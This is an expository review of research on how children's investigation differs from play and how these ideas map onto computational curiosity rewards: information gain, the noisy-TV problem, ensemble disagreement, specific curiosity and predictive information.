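The studies of brain circuits assume, as Hutt did, that an animal is either investigating or playing. Many child psychologists, however, speak of "exploratory play" and regard it as one of the main ways children find out how things work. If they are right, three of Hutt's claims are in doubt: that play has a different motive from investigation, that children learn only incidentally while playing, and that play can keep them from learning. She had little evidence for the last claim beyond the boy who missed the buzzer and Schiller's chimpanzee.

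"Incidental" learning can mean that a child learns without trying to, or that a child learns very little. Someone who picks up a language by living abroad learns a great deal without studying, so Hutt could be right in the first sense and wrong in the second.

### A familiar toy with something left to find out

Earlier researchers had found that children design experiments badly and tend to change several things at once, which gave reason to doubt that free play teaches them much about cause and effect. Schulz and Bonawitz (2007), in *Serious fun*, asked whether children might still spend their playtime where there was something to learn.

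They showed 64 four- and five-year-olds a red box with two levers. Pressing the levers made a toy duck and a drinking-straw puppet pop up through the middle of the box. In one group, the child and the experimenter each pressed a lever at the same moment, three times. These children could not tell which lever raised which toy, or whether raising a toy took both levers. Children in three other groups also saw each lever work on its own. The experimenter then set a new yellow box with a single lever beside the red one and left the child with both boxes for a minute.

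Children who had only seen the levers work together spent longer with the old red box than with the new one. In two of the three comparison groups, children spent longer with the new box, and in the third they divided their time about equally. These groups ruled out simpler explanations by matching the first group in how often the toys popped up, in the number of demonstrations, or in never letting the child work the box without the experimenter. All the children had seen the red box for about the same time, so novelty does not explain why only some went back to it.

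Of the 16 children who had seen only the ambiguous demonstration, 12 pressed each lever separately while they were alone, which showed them what each lever did. But Schulz and Bonawitz report in a footnote that 31% of the children in one comparison group and 50% in the other two did the same, although they already knew what each lever did. Chance could easily produce a gap between 75% and 50% in groups of 16, and the children who stayed longer with the red box had more time to try each lever. So the experiment shows that children went where there was something to find out, but it doesn't show that they knew how to investigate it.

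Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011), in *Where science starts*, tested that second ability with a machine that lit up and played music when certain beads touched it. Some children saw four beads that all worked, while others saw four beads of which only two worked. All the children then saw two new pairs of beads set off the machine, one pair that could be pulled apart and one that was glued together. A child who thinks every bead works has little to learn by testing the new beads singly, but a child who knows that some beads fail cannot tell which bead in a pair is responsible.

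When the children were left alone for a minute, only 1 of the 20 who had seen every bead work pulled the loose pair apart and tried both beads, compared with 9 of 20 and 10 of 20 in two groups that had seen some beads fail. The researchers then ran the experiment again with only the glued pair. Of the 20 children who had seen some beads fail, 9 stood the pair on end, so that one bead touched the machine, and then turned it over to try the other. Only 1 of the 20 who had seen every bead work did this. No adult had demonstrated the technique, and the researchers had not thought of it until they saw children use it in a pilot study.

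In the first experiment, children in every group tried on average about four of the seven kinds of activity that coders distinguished, so the uncertain children were not just livelier. However, the experimenter had said "I wonder what makes the machine go?" to all of them, so the children may not have raised the question themselves, though they mostly pursued it only when they did not know the answer.

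### Shaking a box of marbles

Siegel, Magid and colleagues (2021), in *Children's exploratory play tracks the discriminability of hypotheses*, measured how long children keep looking for an answer. They showed 96 children aged four to eight two tubes holding different numbers of marbles, from one to nine. The experimenter then put the contents of one tube into a box, out of the child's sight. Children could shake the box for as long as they liked before guessing which tube the marbles had come from. Each child did this with four of the study's 16 pairs of tubes.

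Siegel and colleagues estimated how easily a child could tell two numbers of marbles, l and m, apart by ear:

d′ = |ln l − ln m| / σ

where σ stands for how blurred a child's sense of number is. Eight marbles against two gives 1.39/σ, while eight against six gives 0.29/σ, so the second pair is nearly five times harder to tell apart. Across the 16 pairs, the average time children spent shaking the box rose almost in step with the difficulty (r = 0.95). The number of marbles actually in the box made no measurable difference. A child with eight marbles in the box should therefore shake it longer if the other possibility is six than if it is two, although the sound is the same.

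That correlation describes averages. Individual children varied a good deal, but 77 of the 96 tended to shake longer for harder pairs. Siegel and colleagues think children imagine the sound that the other tube would have made and compare it with what they hear. They concede that a simpler rule would also fit. The difficulty in their formula depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so a child who simply noticed that six and eight are close and shook longer would behave the same way.

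In other experiments in the series, the children chose between two boxes without shaking them. In one experiment, both boxes made the same sound because each held a small plastic elephant. The children knew that one box held either the small elephant or a large one, and that the other held either the small elephant or a small pig. When asked to find the small elephant, 79% chose the box where the alternative was the large elephant, which would have sounded different. Another group of children had judged the small elephant and the pig to be the less similar pair, so the choice depended on sound and not on general resemblance. Preschoolers can evidently judge in advance which evidence will help them.

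### Calling it play

The children with the levers, the beads and the marbles were curious and methodical, but they were probably not playing in Hutt's sense. Schulz and Bonawitz counted children as playing with a box whenever they touched it. None of the three teams recorded the signs that Hutt relied on, such as a relaxed face, looking at something else, or making a toy part of a game. The children with the marbles also had a task, since an adult had asked them to guess what was in the box. Hutt would have called it investigation when a child presses one lever and then the other to see which raises the duck.

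On that reading, the experiments support her more than they contradict her. She said that investigation goes on until there is nothing more to find, and the children went back to a box they had already seen because they still had something to find out about it. Similarly, *Not Playing by the Rules* surveys earlier work in which eleven-month-olds tended to bang a toy that seemed to have passed through a wall, and to drop one that seemed to have floated in the air. They stopped if they saw that the wall had a hole in it, as we would expect if they were investigating.

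The bead experiment does count against Hutt's description of investigation as "stimulus-referent", or governed by the object. Both groups of children had the same glued beads, but those who stood them on end were mostly the ones who knew that some beads fail, so what the children did depended as much on their beliefs about the beads as on the beads themselves. Standing the beads on end was also unusual. These children were asking what they could do with the object as a way of finding out what it does, so Hutt's two questions need not come one after the other.

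Wynberg and colleagues describe an example that is harder for Hutt's account to explain. Bobby, aged 18 months, turned a new bottle round in his hands and squeezed the nipple. Milk spurted out, he giggled, and he squeezed it again several times. This much fits Hutt's account, and the change from investigation to play took only seconds. When the bottle was empty, he put a small spoon inside, got an adult to help him close it and shook it to make a noise. He could not have discovered that noise by inspecting the bottle, because it did not rattle until he put the spoon in.

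Hutt's point that repetitive play teaches little does not apply to a child who keeps combining things in new ways, because that child has more chances to come across something unexpected. Experiments that let children play and then test them could show whether they learn much this way.

### The sticks and the clamp

The best known of these is an experiment that Kathy Sylva, Jerome Bruner and Paul Genova published in 1976. Children aged three to five had to get a piece of chalk out of a box that was too far away to reach. Each of their sticks was too short, so they had to clamp two together. Of the children who had first played freely with the materials, 39% solved the problem, compared with 41% of those who had watched an adult demonstrate the whole solution and 8% of those who had no training.

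The result became a standard argument for learning through play, because a few minutes with sticks and clamps seemed to help children as much as being shown the answer. The first doubt about that comparison is that each group had only a few dozen children, so the true success rates of those who played and those who watched could easily differ by 20 points in either direction. The gap between 39% and 8% is much too large to be due to chance.

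The more serious doubt is that an experimenter who knows which children have played, and hopes that playing helps, may unintentionally give them a little more encouragement or time. In 1983 T. Simon and P. K. Smith ran an experiment of this kind in which the person giving the test did not know how each child had spent the earlier session. The children who had played did no better than the others. This result leaves little reason to rely on the original gap, though it does not prove that experimenters' expectations produced all of it.

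Angeline Lillard and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about pretend play in a 2013 review of several decades of research. They considered whether pretending is essential to some part of development, is one of several routes to the same result, or merely accompanies the actual cause, such as time with an attentive adult. They found that the evidence did not support strong claims that pretending has a unique benefit. Many of the studies were small, and in many the testers knew which children had received the play sessions. The review was about pretending, so it offers less evidence on whether children learn from handling objects.

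Even if the children with the sticks did gain something, Hutt could attribute the gain to investigation. Most of them had presumably not used clamps like these before, so on her account they would have begun by finding out what the clamps did. Sylva and her colleagues compared a free session with a demonstration and with no session, but a test of Hutt's claim would have to compare children who were inspecting the clamps with children who already knew them and were playing.

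The same ambiguity affects research on longer-term benefits. *The Efficiency of Infants' Exploratory Play Is Related to Longer-Term Cognitive Development* (2018) describes a study that followed 130 infants over four visits in nine months and measured five aspects of what it calls exploratory play, including interest in new things, imitation and a preference for faces. Infants kept their standing relative to others of their age on only one measure, efficiency, which was how well they found the different functions of a toy that had several. Infants who scored higher on efficiency later had larger vocabularies, and among the 38 children whom the researchers tested again at age three, they had higher IQ scores.

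Finding out what a toy does is investigation by Hutt's definition, so this study links investigation with later ability. It cannot show that exploring made the children cleverer, because quick infants may find the functions sooner. But Hutt and Bhavnani had found that older children's originality was associated with inventive use of a toy, not with investigation alone. The two results are compatible, because IQ tests mainly measure whether answers are correct, while Hutt and Bhavnani's test measured how unusual they were.

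### Taking the long way round

If play were a method of inquiry, children at play should avoid wasted effort. But in *Not Playing by the Rules*, Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz propose that they often go to trouble they could easily avoid, to reach goals that hardly matter. Schulz had earlier taken part in all three of the experiments with levers, beads and marbles.

They tested this with 38 four- and five-year-olds in two rooms. One room had pencils in a cup on a low desk and more pencils stuck to the wall, some so high that a child had to jump for them. The other had a box of stickers at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet. The adult asked each child for help getting the pencil or the stickers in one room, and suggested a game of getting them in the other. Seven of the 38 children did something needlessly difficult when asked to help, compared with 25 when invited to play.

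Chu and Schulz then had children search for a ball they needed for a ramp. The ball was equally likely to be in a single drawer on one side of the room or in one of twelve drawers on the other. Opening the single drawer first makes sense because it shows which side the ball is on, which yields one bit of information, while opening one of the twelve yields only about a quarter of a bit. In a second version, children looked for a musical button on a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. Afterwards the adult offered a game of hide-and-seek and asked which set the child wanted to play with.

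| Task | Chose the harder way when asked to help | Chose the harder way when invited to play |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching stickers | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Fetching a pencil | 7 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Searching, ages four and five | 9 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Searching, ages four and five, repeat study | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Searching, age three | 17 of 29 | 22 of 29 |

When asked, most of the four- and five-year-olds knew that the smaller set was easier to search. The three-year-olds mostly did not, and they favoured the larger set in both situations, so their choices reveal little about play.

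The search is weaker evidence than the errands, because children could have understood the adult's question differently. A child asked which drawers to play with could reasonably suppose that the adult would hide the ball in whichever set the child picked. A single drawer would then leave nothing to look for, so a child who enjoys finding things out would choose the twelve. This objection doesn't apply to the spiral, because the stickers are in plain view and a child learns nothing about them by walking round it. One child went round five times, and at one point put the stickers back so as to go round again.

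The children may also have been doing what they thought the adult wanted, since she had used the word "play" or "game". Chu and Schulz acknowledge this but expect that children told to do whatever they liked would have set themselves even odder tasks. Thirteen of the 38 children took the easy way even when invited to play, so needless effort is common in play but not required for it. Children do seem to treat such effort as a sign of play. In another experiment by Chu and Schulz, 24 children heard three stories in which one character did a job directly and another did it awkwardly, for instance by hopping in a circle to fetch a key. Asked who was playing, 14 children chose the awkward character every time and 9 did so twice. The awkward actions were more eye-catching, which may partly explain these choices.

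Chu and Schulz suggest that such goals give children practice in inventing problems and plans rather than in gathering facts. A child who looked only where learning seemed likely would miss whatever nobody could have expected. Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024), in *In praise of folly*, go further, arguing that even a foolish or impossible goal gives structure to thinking, because a person can judge ideas and plans by whether they would serve it. A child who decides to cross the dining room without touching the floor has to work out a route over the furniture, and may think of a use for a cushion that they otherwise wouldn't have.

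This would explain why a tendency to waste effort might survive evolution, and it has some appeal for designers of learning programs that set their own goals. But so far it is an argument about what play could be good for, and the experiments with pencils and stickers did not test whether the children thought of anything new afterwards. A test could have some children make up their own challenges with a set of objects while others spend as long on an assigned challenge, then give both groups a new problem. The tester would have to be unaware of which child had done what, or the result would be open to the same criticism as the one with the sticks.

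### Which of Hutt's claims survives

Of the proposed differences between investigation and play, the difference in motive withstands this objection best. Children trying to understand a toy adjust what they do to how much they don't know, and infants stop investigating when they see the explanation. The child who kept walking round the spiral had no question for an explanation to answer. The evidence is indirect, though, because Chu and Schulz compared play with running errands, not with investigating. A closer test would let a child settle into an activity with the two-lever box, then have an adult reveal which lever raises the duck. A child who then lost interest was probably investigating, and one who carried on was probably playing. Records of each move, such as those Colantonio and colleagues analysed, would show clearly whether the child had lost interest if they also noted where the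 child was looking.

Whether investigation and play differ in what children learn is much less certain. Hutt was probably right that learning is not usually the aim of play, but none of this evidence shows that children learn little while playing. The experiments that seemed to show they learn a lot have not held up well, and the more careful ones mostly concern investigation. Bobby's rattle and the proposals about foolish goals suggest that play may teach different things, such as what happens when a child combines objects or how to plan within a rule. None of these studies measured what the same children learned about the same object in each state, so children could learn more in either.

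Hutt's claim that play can prevent learning is true in a limited sense, because a child busy with one game is not trying out the rest of the toy. But play does not make children careless searchers. Chu and Schulz had usable recordings of 22 children who chose the toy with eight buttons for their game and did not find the music at the first press. Eighteen of them tried the buttons in order round the circle, as an efficient investigator would. They had a reason to search thoroughly because finding the music was the point of the game, whereas the boy who missed the buzzer had chosen a game that did not need a buzzer.

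## Investigation as expected information gain

The children with the levers, beads and marbles explored most when they had most to find out. To build an agent that does the same, a designer needs a way to estimate, before the agent acts, how much an action will teach it. Little and Sommer proposed such a measure in *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (2011) and revised it in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops* (2013). They suggested that this measure corresponds to Hutt's investigation and that a second term could represent play.

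### Missing information

The agent in this model is always in one of a fixed set of states, such as the rooms of a maze, and chooses from a fixed list of actions. Each action takes it to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. The agent can see which state it is in but does not know the probabilities at the start. It receives no outside reward, and its only task is to learn what each action does in each state.

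Let p(s′ | s, a) be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and q(s′ | s, a) the agent's estimate. Little and Sommer measure the agent's ignorance by its missing information:

I_M = Σ_{s,a} Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) · log₂ [p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′ | s, a)]

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's estimated probabilities are from the true ones and is zero when they match. Suppose pushing a lever rings a bell nine times in ten and otherwise sounds a buzzer. An agent that gives each sound a probability of one half is missing 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits of information about that lever. The outer sum adds these amounts over every action in every state.

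The agent improves its estimates by counting. In the simplest case,

q(s′ | s, a) = (1 + n′) / (N + n)

where n is how often the agent has taken the action in that state, n′ is how often this led to s′, and N is the number of possible outcomes. The extra 1 acts as if the agent had already seen each outcome once, so a single ring does not convince it that the lever always rings. Little and Sommer proved that estimates of this kind, which average over all the worlds the agent considers possible, leave the least missing information on average.

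### What the next push is worth

When an action leads to a particular outcome s*, the agent replaces its estimate q with an updated estimate q*. Its missing information then falls by

Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) · log₂ [q*(s′ | s, a) / q(s′ | s, a)]

The agent cannot work this out in advance, because it knows neither p nor which outcome will occur. Little and Sommer's solution is to average over what might happen. The agent considers each possible outcome in turn, weighted by its current estimate of how likely that outcome is. For each one it uses q*, the best estimate it would then have, in place of p. This gives the predicted information gain:

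PIG(s, a) = Σ_{s*} q(s* | s, a) · Σ_{s′} q*(s′ | s, a) · log₂ [q*(s′ | s, a) / q(s′ | s, a)]

The inner sum is the divergence of the updated estimate from the current one. The theorem in the 2011 preprint has the two estimates in the opposite order, but its proof and the 2013 article support the order given here.

Take a lever that the agent has never pushed and that can sound a bell or a buzzer. The agent gives each a probability of one half. If the bell rings, the estimates become 2/3 and 1/3, and the divergence is

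2/3 · log₂(4/3) + 1/3 · log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.082 bits

A buzz would give the same figure, so the first push is worth about 0.082 bits. (The reversed formula would give 0.085.) After four rings and four buzzes the estimates are again one half each, but another ring would move them only to 6/11 and 5/11, so the next push is worth about 0.006 bits. The agent makes the same prediction before the first and ninth pushes, but the ninth is worth much less because eight observations now support that prediction.

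A single push can reduce the agent's missing information by more than predicted, or increase it. If the lever always rings the bell, the first push removes 0.415 bits. If the lever is truly random, the first push adds 0.085 bits, because the agent's initial guess was exactly right and the push moves it away. The predicted 0.082 bits is an average over all the levers the agent considers possible. In simulations, the predicted gain closely matched the average gain agents made.

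Predicted information gain falls with exposure, as children's investigation of Hutt's box did, but it does not reproduce the children's return to investigation after a discovery. Suppose a lever has rung eight times and never buzzed. The predicted gain from the next push is 0.0050 bits. If that push produces a buzz, the predicted gain from the following push is 0.0047 bits, so the surprise does not increase the agent's incentive to investigate. An agent in this model starts with a complete list of actions and outcomes, so it can be wrong about how likely a buzz is but can never encounter something it had not considered.

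### Three simulated worlds

Little and Sommer tested the measure on 200 randomly generated worlds of each of three kinds. They gave the agents correct prior knowledge of how each kind was generated.

- In "Dense Worlds", each of four actions can lead to any of ten states, with randomly chosen probabilities.
- "Mazes" have 36 rooms. The four actions usually move the agent up, down, left or right, but 30 transporters in the walls send it to one particular room.
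- "1-2-3 Worlds" have ten states (20 in the preprint) and three actions. The first action always leads to the same state, the second to either of two states and the third to any of three, with equal chances.

One agent chose actions at random. A "greedy" agent took the available action with the highest predicted information gain. A third agent could jump to any state before each action, which no animal or robot can do, so it showed the fastest learning possible. Little and Sommer compared the greedy and jumping agents' missing information, summed over time, to measure how much having to act from its current state slowed an agent's learning.

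| World | Greedy agent's excess over the jumping agent | Greedy agent compared with random action | Effect of planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Worlds | 2% | No better | None needed |
| Mazes | 259% | No better | Largest gain |
| 1-2-3 Worlds | 127% | Better | Moderate gain |

In Dense Worlds an agent can hardly avoid going everywhere, so acting at random is nearly ideal. A maze is harder because an agent soon learns about the nearby rooms and the remaining information is many steps away, so a greedy agent has no reason to go toward it.

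Little and Sommer therefore let an agent plan ten steps ahead with a method called value iteration. The agent starts with Q(s, a) = PIG(s, a) and repeatedly recalculates

Q(s, a) = PIG(s, a) + γ · Σ_{s′} q(s′ | s, a) · max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)

where γ, set to 0.95 in the 2013 article, makes later gains count for slightly less. An untried action worth 0.082 bits, three certain steps away, adds 0.95³ × 0.082 ≈ 0.070 bits to the value of the first step towards it. That is far more than the 0.006 bits from pushing a well-tested lever again. The agent plans with its own imperfect model, but this cost it little. An otherwise identical agent that planned with the true probabilities did better only in mazes, and not by much.

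The planning agent also learned faster in mazes and 1-2-3 Worlds than agents using older methods. One of these agents went wherever it had been least often, much like an agent with a counting bonus. It did better than random action in mazes but worse in the other two worlds. Visit counts are a poor guide to what remains to be learned. In a 1-2-3 World, for example, one try is enough to learn what the first action does, but the third action takes at least three. Another agent received a reward for how much its model had changed the last time it tried an action. It did worse than random action at first and caught up later, which suggests that looking ahead to the next change works better than rewarding the last one.

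The evidence about people is less clear. Psychologists had already used the same formula to describe how people choose tests of a hypothesis, without deriving it from missing information. But two other measures of expected change in belief fit people's choices about as well. Little and Sommer found that the three measures give very different results in 1-2-3 Worlds, so an experiment modelled on those worlds might show which one people use.

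### Navigation and reward

Measuring missing information favours an agent designed to reduce it, so Little and Sommer also tested whether the agents' models were useful for other tasks. They interrupted exploration at several points and had each agent use its model to plan a route from one state to another. In a second test, they assigned random rewards to all the states, told the agent the rewards, and had it plan how to collect as much as possible in 100 steps. They compared each plan with the best possible plan in the true world.

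The planning agent was always in the top group on both tests in all three kinds of world, and no other realistic agent was. It beat BOSS even at navigation, although BOSS was a reinforcement learner that practised travelling to targets it picked at random. This is good evidence that learning for its own sake can prepare an agent for tasks it has not yet met. But Little and Sommer reported average ranks, which do not show how much worse the other agents' plans were.

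The simulations also favoured the method because the worlds were small, the agents could always see which state they were in, and they started with accurate prior knowledge. The preprint reports that agents could learn one setting of that prior as they explored and soon catch up with agents that were given it, but a child or a robot is not given even the prior's general form. Value iteration also assumes that an action will yield the same amount of information each time, but the second push of the untried lever is worth only 0.044 bits. A ten-step plan that assumes 0.082 bits for every push therefore overestimates the total gain.

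### The random-noise trap

Little and Sommer's agents kept a record for every action in every state, which is impossible for an agent that sees the world through a camera. Deep reinforcement learning replaces these records with neural networks. Designers have often given such agents a simpler intrinsic reward, the error in their prediction of what they will see next. This works well when an action always has the same result, because errors then come only from ignorance and disappear as the agent learns.

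Where outcomes are partly random, prediction errors never disappear. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of moving leaves. An agent cannot predict every pixel, so it would keep being rewarded for watching the leaves although they have no bearing on anything it does. Researchers usually call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about a television that changes channel at random. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes an experiment that put such a television in a simulated maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. The agents learned far more slowly, although some still reached the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough.

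Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, proved a general result that explains the trap. If surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the agent gave to what happened, and the agent updates its beliefs correctly, then

expected surprise = information gain + irreducible noise

For the lever with one prior count for each sound, the expected surprise of the first push is 1 bit, of which 0.279 bits is information and 0.721 bits is noise. After four rings and four buzzes, the expected surprise is still 1 bit, but only 0.069 bits of it is information. An agent rewarded for surprise therefore receives a full bit of reward for every push, however long it has been pushing. The information figures here are larger than Little and Sommer's because they measure what a push reveals about the lever's true probabilities, while Little and Sommer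 counted only the resulting improvement in predicting the next push. Both kinds of gain approach zero as the agent learns.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measured the effect of the trap on a grid where each square showed the agent 200 binary pixels. Half of the grid was learnable, and in the other half the pixels changed at random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, an agent rewarded for prediction error had learned almost nothing. Its average error on the learnable half was 7.11, while guessing one half for every pixel would give 7.07. An agent rewarded for improvement in its predictions, known as learning progress, had an error of 2.94.

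Elmoznino and colleagues found the same pattern in three other tasks. One was Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden code of coloured pegs from feedback on each guess. Surprise was a nearly perfect reward in the ordinary game. But when the researchers made the feedback misleading for guesses that used one colour, agents that sought surprise did worse than agents that guessed at random. This makes sense, because a random player wastes only some of its guesses on that colour, while a surprise-seeker has a reason to prefer it.

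One early remedy was to have the agent predict only those features of the scene that its actions can affect, which excludes the leaves. But according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this fails when the agent holds the remote control, since the random pictures then depend on what the agent does. Information gain avoids this problem, provided that the agent counts only what it learns about how the world works. Such an agent gains nothing from throwing a die that it knows to be fair. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can also count learning the present state of the world as a gain. Every throw of the die would then be worth log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, because the agent does not know which face will come up, and it could throw the die for ever.

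### Estimating information gain in large networks

An exact calculation would require the agent to consider every possible setting of its network's weights, which is not feasible. The most common substitute is an ensemble, a handful of networks that learn from the same experience but start from different random weights. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, if the ensemble stands in for all the models that fit the data, the expected information gain equals the disagreement among its members. With M networks that predict p₁ to p_M, this is

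H(average of the p_m) − average of the H(p_m)

where H is the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. If three networks give the bell probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Their own uncertainties average 0.815 bits, so a push is worth about 0.185 bits. If all three have learned that the lever is random, each predicts 0.5 and the gain is zero. The ensemble does not fall for the noisy television because its members come to agree that they cannot predict it.

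Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, dealt with a weakness that Little and Sommer's planner shares. An agent that plans by imagining its next fifteen steps may count the same gap in its knowledge at every step, although the first visit would largely fill it. Their reward for step t is

r_t = log(D_t + c − R_t)

where D_t is the ensemble's disagreement at that step, c is a constant that reflects the noise in the data, and R_t is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the plan already cover. If D_t = 1 and c = 0.1, a step that explores something new has 1.1 inside the logarithm. A step that repeats the first step exactly has only 1.1 − 1/1.1 ≈ 0.19.

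Small ensembles also limit how much information an agent can gain. Finding out which of five networks is right can yield at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, so a single imagined observation may use up all the available information and leave no reward for later steps. Joseph and colleagues changed how they summarise disagreement among the networks to avoid this. Without that change, an agent in a simulated maze stopped finding new areas early in training.

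Joseph and colleagues compared their reward with six others on twelve tasks, including simulated mazes and robot manipulation. Five of the tasks had a noisy television. In the three noisy grid-world tasks, every method except theirs and Plan2Explore, an earlier method based on the same ensemble, fell to almost no successes. Their method also had the best overall score, but a method that rewards an agent for reaching varied states had about twice as many successes in a noise-free maze with obstacles. Another method did best in one noisy task, and they could not explain why. They ran each method five times per task and used only short imagined plans, so the ranking may change for agents that have to look hundreds of steps ahead.

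Elmoznino and colleagues tried to avoid training an ensemble. They trained a sequence model, the kind of network behind language models, on records from many randomly generated environments, then froze its weights. Such a model can adapt its predictions to a new environment using only the record so far. They scored each observation by comparing how well the model predicted the rest of the record with that observation included and with it hidden. An agent trained on this reward avoided the trap in the three noisy tasks, and when learning an unknown function it did as well as an agent trained directly on the test it would face.

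This method works reliably only when the result of an action does not depend on the present state, as in Mastermind, where the player may try any guess at any time. In a maze, seeing which room you are in helps you predict the next room even if you already know the map, so the reward includes more than what you learn about the map. The researchers proved that no reward built from a finite number of the model's predictions equals information gain in every world where results depend on the present state. This is true of mazes and robotics, so ensembles remain more practical for them.

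Papers differ on how well founded these methods are. *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (2026), a paper on robots that explore by touch, says that exploration by model disagreement has strong theoretical guarantees. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) says that bonuses for information gain and ensemble disagreement drive exploration in deep reinforcement learning without guarantees on regret, the reward an agent loses by not acting optimally from the start. Both claims could be true if the guarantees hold for mathematically simpler agents, but the guarantees would then be little help with a large network, where the evidence is mostly experimental.

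### Five properties of specific curiosity

Information gain can tell an agent where there is something to learn, but human curiosity involves more than that. Ady and colleagues drew five properties of specific curiosity from research on people and other animals:

- **Directedness:** a curious person acts to answer a particular question, about something they know they do not know.
- **Cessation when satisfied:** the motivation ends once they have the answer.
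- **Voluntary exposure:** people seek out things that will make them curious, such as mystery novels.
- **Transience:** curiosity ends when something else takes the person's attention.
- **Coherent long-term learning:** new questions tend to build on what the person already knows.

The evidence for these properties varies. In experiments by Golman and colleagues, people were more willing to work for the solution to a puzzle immediately after trying it than 24 hours later, which partly supports transience. Few researchers have directly tested whether curiosity stops once it is satisfied, perhaps because the answer seems obvious.

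Ady and colleagues argue that most intrinsic rewards differ from specific curiosity because they arrive after the agent has seen something new, and so draw it back to a place that is no longer new. A reader who wants to know who committed the murder in a novel does not go back to the page that raised the question. This objection applies to rewards for prediction error and to the backward-looking agent that Little and Sommer tested. It applies much less to planning with predicted information gain, which assigns a value to an action before the agent has tried it.

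Of the five properties, cessation is the one that predicted information gain comes closest to capturing. An action loses value as the agent learns its effects, immediately if one try is enough and gradually if the results are random. Predicted information gain captures directedness only partly. The agent travels to places where it can learn, but it seeks information in general rather than the answer to a particular question, so it would stop reading a mystery a page before the end if it expected to learn more from another book.

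The other three are missing. A planning agent will go to a place that leads to new information, but only until it has learned what is there. It does not acquire a lasting taste for places, such as bookshops, that have raised good questions before. Its curiosity does not fade either, since an unanswered question keeps its value however long the agent has been busy elsewhere. The measure also does not favour learning that connects with earlier knowledge, because a bit of missing information counts the same whatever action or state it is about. Little and Sommer recognised this and suggested giving some kinds of information more weight.

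Not all of these gaps are faults, since an agent that never forgets an open question may explore more thoroughly than a person would. But Little and Sommer's agent assumes that probabilities never change. Unlike a rat, it would therefore have no reason to explore a familiar place again after an absence, even though the place may have changed.

Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022), in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, built a simple agent with directedness, cessation and voluntary exposure. It moved around a grid of 11 by 11 squares. Whenever it reached the central square, the program picked a random target near the top of the grid and gave the agent a temporary set of values that led straight to it. These values disappeared on arrival. A separate, permanent set recorded the agent's long-term preferences, which it adjusted by

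δ = R + γ · V(x′) − [V(x) + V_curious(x)]

where x and x′ are the present and next squares, R is the outside reward (always zero here), V is the permanent value and V_curious the temporary one. Because V_curious is never positive, subtracting it raises the permanent value of squares where the agent has been curious. Over 30 trials of 5,000 steps, the central square gained the most value and the targets gained little, so the agent went back more and more directly to the place that made it curious and had no lasting interest in the answers.

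This shows that the three properties can work together, but Ady and colleagues did the hardest part for the agent by deciding in advance which square would make it curious and which squares could satisfy that curiosity. A person has to notice that they lack some information and work out what would provide it. In a small world, an agent can do part of this by using predicted information gain to identify the actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

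## Play as predictable variety, control and self-chosen goals

An agent that seeks only information gain has no reason to act once it can predict the results of all its actions. The children in Hutt's study began to play at about that point. A model of play therefore needs a reward that can stay high when there is little left to learn, and researchers have proposed several. Little and Sommer suggested predictive information, which is high when experience is both varied and predictable. Empowerment measures how much influence an agent's actions have over what it will later observe. Other researchers build agents that set their own goals and practise reaching them. Nobody designed these methods to reproduce Hutt's results, so the children's behaviour with the box is a fair test of each.

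### Predictive information

Predictive information is how much past observations tell about future ones. In its simplest form, which Nihat Ay and colleagues applied to simulated robots in 2008, it compares only successive observations:

PI = H(next observation) − H(next observation | present observation)

Both terms measure uncertainty in bits. The first is the uncertainty for someone who knows only how often each observation occurs, so it measures variety. The second is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the present observation.

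Suppose a toy can ring, buzz, light up or click. A child who cycles through these effects in a fixed order produces each one a quarter of the time, which gives a variety of 2 bits. Each effect determines the next, so there is no uncertainty to subtract, and the child's score for predictable variety is also 2 bits.

| What the child experiences | Variety | Uncertainty left | Predictive information |
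|---|---|---|---|
| Four effects in a fixed order | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| The same order 70% of the time, each other effect 10% | 2 bits | 1.36 bits | 0.64 bits |
| Bell and silence in turn, from patting the lever | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| A steady ring, from holding the lever down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random flicker in four colours | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |

The steady ring scores 0 because nothing changes, and the flicker scores 0 because the present colour doesn't help predict the next. An agent with this reward would therefore not get stuck on random noise.

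Robots that maximise predictive information behave in varied ways. In *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (2013), simple neural networks controlled the robots and continually adjusted themselves to increase a modified form of predictive information. The robots systematically explored their range of behaviour. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) describes videos of simulated robots with this reward as showing apparently playful behaviour. This is weak evidence that the robots were playing, because people judge play largely by how it looks.

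Little and Sommer had a better reason for linking predictive information to play. Information gain is highest when an agent's model of the world is poor, while predictive information can be high only when the agent can predict what it will sense. They called exploration for information gain "learning-driven" and exploration for predictive information "stimulation-driven". In their view, a stimulation-driven agent rehearses what it has learned across a wide range of situations. This would explain why play tends to follow investigation, and why the children in Hutt's study hardly ever played with the silent box, which offered little variety.

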